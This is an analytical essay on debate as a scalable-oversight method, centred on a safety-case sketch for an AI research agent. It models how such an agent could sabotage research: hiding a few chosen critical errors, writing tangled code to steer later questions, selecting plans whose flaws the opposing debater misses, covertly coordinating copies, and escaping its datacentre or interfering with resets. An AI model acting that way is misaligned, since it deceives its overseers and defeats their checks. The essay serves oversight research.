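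Systematic errors are worse than random ones because repeating the debate doesn't average them out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Irving explained in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen that debate speeds up a huge evaluation that a person could in principle carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, the full evaluation may give the wrong answer, and a protocol that reproduces it faithfully will give the same one. An adversary can therefore still benefit by choosing questions that people reliably get wrong.

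Alice may also be able to choose a misleading set of subclaims. In the example, someone has to check that the 99 papers are the relevant literature and that Alice hasn't left out the ones that disagree with her. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a set of subclaims settles a claim, and they let the rules reject any decomposition where this is unclear. The assumption seems reasonable for a vote among published papers, but if the claim is that a bridge will survive a century of storms, deciding what would settle it may be the hardest part.

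The protocol also rejects some true claims. Suppose the bridge is safe, but the only argument for its safety has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Alice can't present them in one round without exceeding the sensitivity limit, and if she spreads them over many rounds, Bob needs about 1,000 debates to check them. When neither "yes" nor "no" has a stable argument, Alice loses whichever answer she gives, so her loss shows only that she hasn't established her answer. Someone who wants to make debate useless on a subject can choose such questions.

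Barnes and Christiano anticipated this limit in 2020. They wrote that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no argument of either sort. Li and colleagues' lower bound supports the view about which arguments we can trust, as long as people can only be asked for their judgement, but it does not show how many decisions are affected.

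### Independent evidence

In the first version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for a general source of stable arguments. They assumed that for every human judgement an argument needs, someone can find s other questions that bear on it. The answer to each question must indicate the correct judgement with high probability, whatever the other answers are. Alice then replaces the single judgement with a majority vote among the s answers. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who used it to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

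Voting of this kind protects against errors in individual judgements, but it can't reduce the sensitivity that comes from a long list of requirements, because sensitivities multiply from one level to the next and none is below 1. For the bridge with 50 requirements, each vote among five successful tests has a sensitivity of 5/3, which raises the total from 50 to about 83. The example with 99 papers has a lower total sensitivity because the claim depends directly on the vote.

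Evidence that looks independent may also share a hidden source. The unreviewed note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* (2026) calculates how much this can raise the error rate. Suppose each of nine pieces of evidence is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in about one in 30,000 cases. If all nine are wrong exactly when a shared assumption is wrong, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time. Adding a thousand more pieces that rely on the same assumption doesn't lower that rate, and someone who examines one piece at a time sees the same 5 percent error rate as in the independent case.

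Even a weak correlation matters. For a large number of votes, each wrong with probability p and with a correlation of r between any two errors, a standard inequality named after Cantelli limits the chance of a wrong majority to

σ² / (σ² + (1/2 − p)²), where σ² = r · p · (1 − p).

With p at 5 percent and r at 0.01, the limit is about 0.2 percent, however many votes there are. The note describes a correlation of 0.01 as capping the evidence at the equivalent of 100 independent votes. That comparison is right about how much the share of wrong votes varies, but it makes the evidence sound safer than it is, because 100 independent votes would practically never produce a wrong majority.

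When the correlation is weak, an adversary does more damage by making just over half of the pieces of evidence fail together than by making all of them fail, because she can do so more often without raising the correlation. So the note isn't quite right, in this case, to present a blind spot that makes every piece fail together as the worst case.

Bounded-sensitivity debate doesn't need independent evidence to catch lies. If all 66 papers rely on a survey with a coding mistake that the judge can recognise, then all 66 subclaims are false. The shared error makes Bob's search easier, because he finds a false subclaim on his first try. If the judge can't recognise the mistake, all 66 papers count in Alice's favour. Independence matters for the step from "most papers support the assumption" to "the assumption is justified", which the protocol takes for granted.

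Asking the judge about each piece of evidence can't show whether the pieces are independent. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, that takes other knowledge, such as how the evidence was produced. The debaters could debate that too, but it isn't clear that people can judge it. The note suggests measuring the correlation over many past debates with the same model and rejecting votes when Cantelli's limit is too high, but it acknowledges that a patient adversary could first build up a record of low correlation. Shared errors seem especially likely when one model, or several similar models, produce all the evidence.

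### Translation without parallel texts

Some knowledge may have no stable argument to support it. Barnes gives an example, which she credits to Christiano, of a model trained on a great deal of text in English and in another language, but on no translations between them. The model may learn to understand both languages and still have no simple way to prove what a word means.

Suppose Alice says that a word means "great success" and Bob says it means "minor success". Alice can point to passages where her meaning fits better, but each is weak evidence, and the judge has to know what the other words in a passage mean to interpret it. The debaters might disagree about those words too.

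As with the vote among papers, the difficulty of a vote among passages depends on how lopsided it is. If 600 of 1,000 passages favour Alice's meaning, 100 of them have to be wrong to remove her majority, and the sensitivity is 6. If 520 favour it, 20 wrong ones are enough, and the sensitivity is 26. When the debate has to go three levels deep to explain the other words, ρ^d is 216 in the first case and 17,576 in the second, so the slightly weaker pattern in the text makes the debate take about 80 times as much work.

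Alice may also be unable to give the evidence. An honest Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim, and a model that translates well may not remember the thousands of passages it learned a word from. In that case, this protocol couldn't verify the model's knowledge of the word, even if the passages together supported it overwhelmingly.

### Short arguments and stable ones

An honest debater can often choose between a short argument whose steps all have to hold and a longer one with more support. The quantity that matters to the judge is ρ^d. The explanation of the melting ice cube needs all three of its claims to be true, so its sensitivity is 3, but someone who accepts simple physical facts can check all of them. An argument with three levels of two-thirds majorities is stable at every step but still needs dozens of checks. Stability becomes valuable when the alternative is an argument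 with hundreds or thousands of steps that all have to hold.

When another reader of the post with Brown-Cohen asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Irving added a third requirement to stability and compactness, that Alice know the answers to her own subclaims. Without it, he said, an algebraic trick could make any argument stable. The trick replaces a list of true-or-false answers with a formula that agrees with the list and also has values at many points in between. Changing one answer changes the formula almost everywhere, so a random check is likely to detect the change. But to calculate a value in between, Alice may have to combine every answer on the list, which for the possible factors of RSA-2048 is as infeasible as trying them all.

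Jacob Pfau proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a certain theorem. The test could show how often people or models find arguments that meet all three requirements. He meant these questions to stand in for research advice in general, such as which experiment to run next. He argued that models already seem to carry over skills from tasks with checkable answers to vaguer ones, so the practical value of debate depends on how hard it is to make them do this more reliably.

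An honest debater might offer seven hints about whether the textbook uses theorem Y, such as its place in the chapter, the wording of the assumptions and the exercises that follow. If five point to Y, two would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the sensitivity is 2.5. But the hints may all reflect the same idea of what a natural proof looks like, in which case they would fail together if the textbook's author had unusual taste. Researchers who have the book can count how often this happens. They could also record ρ^d for each honest argument to find the share of these questions that debate can settle with a given amount of resources.

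## An AI research agent: who chooses the questions

In the cases so far, someone fixed the question before the debate began. The physics puzzles came from a book, the reading passages came from a dataset, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate assumes that each question is drawn from a distribution μ that Alice can't influence. An AI agent working on a research project makes thousands of decisions, and each one can change what it has to decide next. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, describes how a company might use debate to supervise such an agent.

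### The agent and the argument for its safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI company that uses an AI system to do some of its AI research. Each project would take a person 5 to 15 days and might involve deciding how a program that operates a computer should store what it has already seen. Questions that involve value judgements are out of scope.

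The company runs two copies of the system. One advises staff on research ideas and priorities but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, then sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues most closely examine the danger of sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, runs misleading experiments or hides bugs in its code.

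Alice and Bob debate every action the agent takes, including whether it is the right next step. Staff also train a version of the model to check the finished paper for problems such as untrue claims. They use the paper only if it passes several separate debates.

The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the debaters so good that neither could do much better with a different strategy.
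2. When they play this well, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below a limit ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could defend all four with current techniques. For the first, nobody knows how to show that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding some winning strategies.

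Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process that explores every branch of every argument and asks a person about each leaf. That process would reach any hidden flaw, so if Alice wins by hiding one, debate gives a different answer. They therefore assume a protocol that prevents this. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. Its guarantee turned out to hold on average over μ and to require stable arguments for nearly all questions.

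Nobody has shown that research questions have such arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank in their diagram. They suspect that research taste, which comes from seeing many examples, may be hard to defend step by step. They also worry that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, as one did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

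### When a few errors don't matter

The fourth claim depends on an idea from Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let h be the most harm one decision can do, L the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more, compared with a system that always does what its developers want, than an amount proportional to

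h · L · √T.

Suppose one decision can waste at most $100 of computing time, developers retrain after every decision, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The total loss is at most $10,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. When the questions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, and each mistake in the meantime wastes at most $100. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

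His argument also assumes that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was. Some errors get through debate, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, h · ε′ · T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. If ε′ is 1 percent, this term adds $1 per decision however long training continues, which comes to $10,000 over 10,000 decisions and $1 million over a million.

That may be acceptable when h is $100. But if a single decision could ruin a project worth $1 million, h is $1 million, and the first term alone allows a loss of $100 million over 10,000 decisions. The bound is useless in this case because that loss is 100 times the value of the project.

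Small errors can also add up. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Suppose 100 mistakes each shift a measurement by 0.1 percent. Together they typically shift it by about 1 percent if their directions are random, but by 10 percent if they are all in the same direction.

### A hundred scattered mistakes or one chosen mistake

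Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in a run and gets 1 percent of them, or 100, wrong. One decision is critical because it sets the score at which a new model passes a safety test. If the mistakes fall at random, there is a 1 percent chance that the critical decision is among them. Most of the other mistakes might lead to a repeated experiment or a mislabelled chart.

An agent sabotaging the paper can make its conclusion false by getting the critical decision wrong and everything else right. The agent's error rate is 0.01 percent, a hundredth of what the developers allow, but the conclusion is false every time. If the developers judged the two agents by error rate alone, they would prefer the saboteur.

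Buhl and colleagues account for this by assuming the worst about every error that debate misses. They define Z as the number of bad actions needed for effective sabotage. Suppose Z is 5. If the 100 mistakes fall at random, the chance that they include five particular decisions is about one in 11 billion. But an agent that chooses its mistakes needs only five of the 100 that debate would miss. The fourth claim therefore requires Z to be above 100 in this example. Buhl and colleagues expect the checks on the finished paper to make sabotage harder, but they leave estimating Z to future threat modelling.

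A limit on the average error rate also allows many errors in a single run. Over 100 runs of 10,000 decisions each, a 1 percent limit allows 10,000 errors, so the agent could get every decision wrong in one run and none wrong in the others. A commenter makes a similar point in *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*. If a model has made 1,000 fewer errors than a bound on its total allows, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and stay within the bound. Staff would probably notice a run in which every decision was wrong, but they might miss 300 well-chosen errors in one run.

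Buhl and colleagues also suggest that human error may be rarer where it would do more harm, so most of the mistakes that debate misses would be unimportant. This seems plausible for accidental errors, because people check important things more carefully. It is less reassuring if the agent is looking for the cases where human error is still likely and would do serious harm.

### How an adversary could steer the research

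An outsider would find it hardest to influence which questions are asked. In the safety case, only staff put questions to the system, and the company monitors what they ask the advising copy. An outsider might still influence the staff, for example by publishing a surprising result that they want to check. But he would also have to find questions that defeat Bob. As with the targeted SAT formulas, this takes knowledge of the opponent and plenty of computing power. Even then, Alice would still have to give a false answer, either by mistake or because she takes the opportunity. A user who can submit questions directly doesn't need to influence the staff, but faces the other difficulties.

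Alice has more freedom, because many research tasks are open-ended. If staff ask for a faster way to run safety tests, she can think of thousands of plans. Some will be bad, and a few of those may have flaws that Bob can't find. She needs to recognise such a plan, but she doesn't need to know where its flaw is. If Bob is a copy of her, she can try to refute each bad plan herself and keep the ones she can't refute.

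Her test would have to be very accurate. Suppose she considers 10,000 bad plans, and Bob would miss the flaw in only 10 of them. Her test picks out all 10, but also 1 percent of the others, which is about 100 plans. If she proposes one of these 110 at random, Bob catches her about 91 percent of the time, and training then makes her less likely to try again. To have an even chance of getting a bad plan past Bob, she needs a test that wrongly picks out only one in a thousand of the plans he can refute.

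Training can also do this selection without Alice intending it. If plans with complicated code win slightly more debates because Bob misses more of their flaws, training will make complicated code more common.

Alice's earlier work can also determine what she and Bob debate later. Suppose that early in the run she writes the code that processes all the experimental data. Out of 10,000 later decisions, she could hide a flaw in 10 if the code is clean and in 500 if it is tangled. She can defend the tangled code as the quickest solution without saying anything false.

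In symbols, question number t comes from a distribution

μ(x_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the y's are the agent's earlier outputs. A guarantee on average over a fixed μ doesn't cover this, because two agents that start with the same project can face very different questions by the end of it. A guarantee for each question would still apply, provided the judge is reliable and stable arguments exist.

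To steer in this way, Alice has to foresee which early choices will make later questions hard for Bob and recognise the opportunities when they come, as she does when choosing a plan. Resetting the datacentre after 12 hours limits how far ahead she can usefully plan. But the papers remain, and staff read them before choosing the next question. The advising copy also helps staff set priorities. Buhl and colleagues say that a full safety case would need a separate argument that using the two copies together doesn't increase the risk, for instance through covert coordination.

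An honest agent changes the distribution too, if only because it finishes the easy projects and leaves the harder ones. How quickly this would happen is unclear. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that research on supervising stronger systems has focused mainly on single exchanges and much less on sequences of decisions.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. According to a widely held thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that could physically exist, so greater intelligence wouldn't make computing fundamentally faster. When an AI seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned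 something about the distribution of inputs found in nature.

In this model, the environment poses a sequence of questions. For each one, a proposer answers, the proposer and a responder exchange arguments, and a judge rules. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and nobody tells them the right answer, so they have to learn from the rulings. Lechner and colleagues count the proposer's wrong answers.

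Lechner and colleagues' main results concern debaters who cooperate to learn the truth. If every ruling is correct, the best guarantee for debaters who make no random choices is at most d mistakes, where d now measures how hard the judge is to learn, not the number of rounds in a debate. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, the debaters must make on the order of dk mistakes for some kinds of judge. The researchers also give a method that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any kind of judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is given an answer after each question and k of those answers are false, the learner's error rate eventually approaches the share of false answers, but in debate it may stay far above the share of wrong rulings.

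The proof uses a simple judge and 4d possible arguments. Either the right answer is always "no" and no argument changes the judge's mind, or it is always "yes" and exactly one argument convinces the judge. Suppose d is 20, so there are 80 arguments. The debaters try two per round, and after 40 rounds they know which case holds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make 20 mistakes.

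Now suppose an adversary can make the judge rule wrongly 10 times. The adversary has the judge reject the convincing argument the first 10 times the debaters try it, so it works only on the 11th try. The debaters also don't know which of the 80 arguments it is. Whatever method they use, they make at least about 200 mistakes on average. In a run of 10,000 decisions, wrong rulings on 0.1 percent would lead to wrong answers on 2 percent.

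The adversary's timing matters here. If the 10 wrong rulings fell at random among the 10,000 rounds, there would be a 96 percent chance that none fell in the first 40, in which case the debaters would learn the answer as quickly as before.

Lechner and colleagues built this example to be difficult, and they don't estimate how often real judges resemble it. The debaters in the safety case are also opponents, which may make learning harder. In another of the paper's examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters can be wrong half the time.

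If Lechner and colleagues are right about where superhuman skill comes from, unfamiliar questions could weaken an honest Bob. He may recognise a bad step because he has seen many like it, and he would lose that advantage on a new kind of question. In the coin-flip recipe, even a moderate loss of accuracy sharply reduced his chance of reaching the false claim. Alice also knows less about an unfamiliar subject and may answer wrongly by mistake. But to mislead the judge, she only needs an argument whose flaw Bob can't find.

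The share of questions that allow obfuscated arguments may therefore depend on what the debaters have practised as well as on the questions. An adversary might not need a question that is hard in the complexity-theoretic sense, because an unfamiliar one could be enough. Alice can probably also notice that a question is unlike her training examples more easily than she can predict that Bob will miss a particular flaw. Research produces unfamiliar questions even when nobody is steering it toward them.

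### Defences and their costs

One run of the agent replaces one or two weeks of human work, or roughly 40 to 80 hours. If people spend longer than that checking each run, the company might as well have them do the research.

The safety case already includes continued training during use. This works well for gradual change and for mistakes that do little harm, but the company has to pay for a debate about every action, and retraining takes time. If developers retrain after every 500 decisions, a new kind of question could lead to 500 bad decisions before the first update. Retraining also corrects only the mistakes that debate exposes, and if Alice wins by hiding a flaw, retraining rewards her for hiding it. Buhl and colleagues add that continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it could carry out sabotage with fewer bad actions.

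They accept that this approach fails when one error could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late. They hope the agent could instead propose many actions and debate them before carrying one out. That would prevent some disasters, but every extra proposal gives Alice another chance to find a plan whose flaw Bob misses.

The company could also have people closely examine a random sample of decisions. If there are 100 scattered mistakes among 10,000 decisions, auditing 300 gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, about as long as the work the run replaces. If there is only one mistake, the same audit has a 3 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, people would have to audit 9,500 decisions, which would take nearly 1,600 hours.

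Staff could save time by first listing the decisions where a single error would ruin the result. Auditing 200 of these, including the passing score for the safety test, would take 33 hours. Alice would then look for a critical decision missing from the list. Either way, the auditors must be able to recognise the mistake. If the mistake is in an obfuscated argument, they may have to repeat the experiment to discover that the conclusion is wrong.

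Refusing sensitive arguments gives more protection against a chosen mistake, because the guarantee of bounded-sensitivity debate holds for each question. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting the sensitivity limit, since allowing more sensitive arguments means using more computation to check them. At the earlier example's 293 debates per question, 10,000 decisions would take 2.9 million debates, each ending with a human judgement. Nobody could pay people to make that many judgements, so an AI that imitates human judges would have to make nearly all of them. Buhl and colleagues plan to use such an AI, but warn that it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say.

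Refusal also blocks sound work when the agent has no stable argument for it, and this may include many proofs and programs. If the rules reject 5 percent of the agent's decisions and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each rejected one, the reviews take 83 hours, more than the run saves. Tests or formal proof checkers could handle some of these cases.

The agent could also refer unfamiliar questions to people. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that can make irreversible mistakes but can also ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations. It proves that, under standard assumptions, both the agent's total loss and the number of times it asks grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If the number of requests equaled the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its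 first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 times in its first million. But the method needs a mentor who knows what to do, and debate is meant for questions where people may not know. A dishonest agent could also claim that an unfamiliar question is familiar.

Limiting what one decision can do helps even when nobody can find the flaw. The offline datacentre, the 12-hour runs and the resets all do this. They also make the agent less useful, since it can't look things up online or keep building on the tools it made in an earlier run. Isolation can also fail. Buhl and colleagues list escape from the datacentre among the threats, and warn that the agent could interfere with the resets.

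The finished paper is the hardest part to limit, because the company wants to act on it. Requiring it to pass ten debates helps if each debate has a reasonable chance of exposing a false conclusion. If that chance is 50 percent and the debates are independent, a paper with a false conclusion passes all ten only 0.1 percent of the time. But if the flaw is hidden well enough that each debate has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the paper passes 90 percent of the time. The requirement also blocks some sound papers: if each debate wrongly rejects them 5 percent of the time, 40 percent fail at least one.

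The company can also limit the harm by not basing any important decision on a single paper. Before adopting a new safety test, for example, it could have its own researchers repeat the main experiment. That might take several of the days that the agent was supposed to save, so the company could do this for only a few papers. It would have to choose them by how much harm a false conclusion could do, because an agent that deliberately chose where to make mistakes could still have a nearly perfect record.
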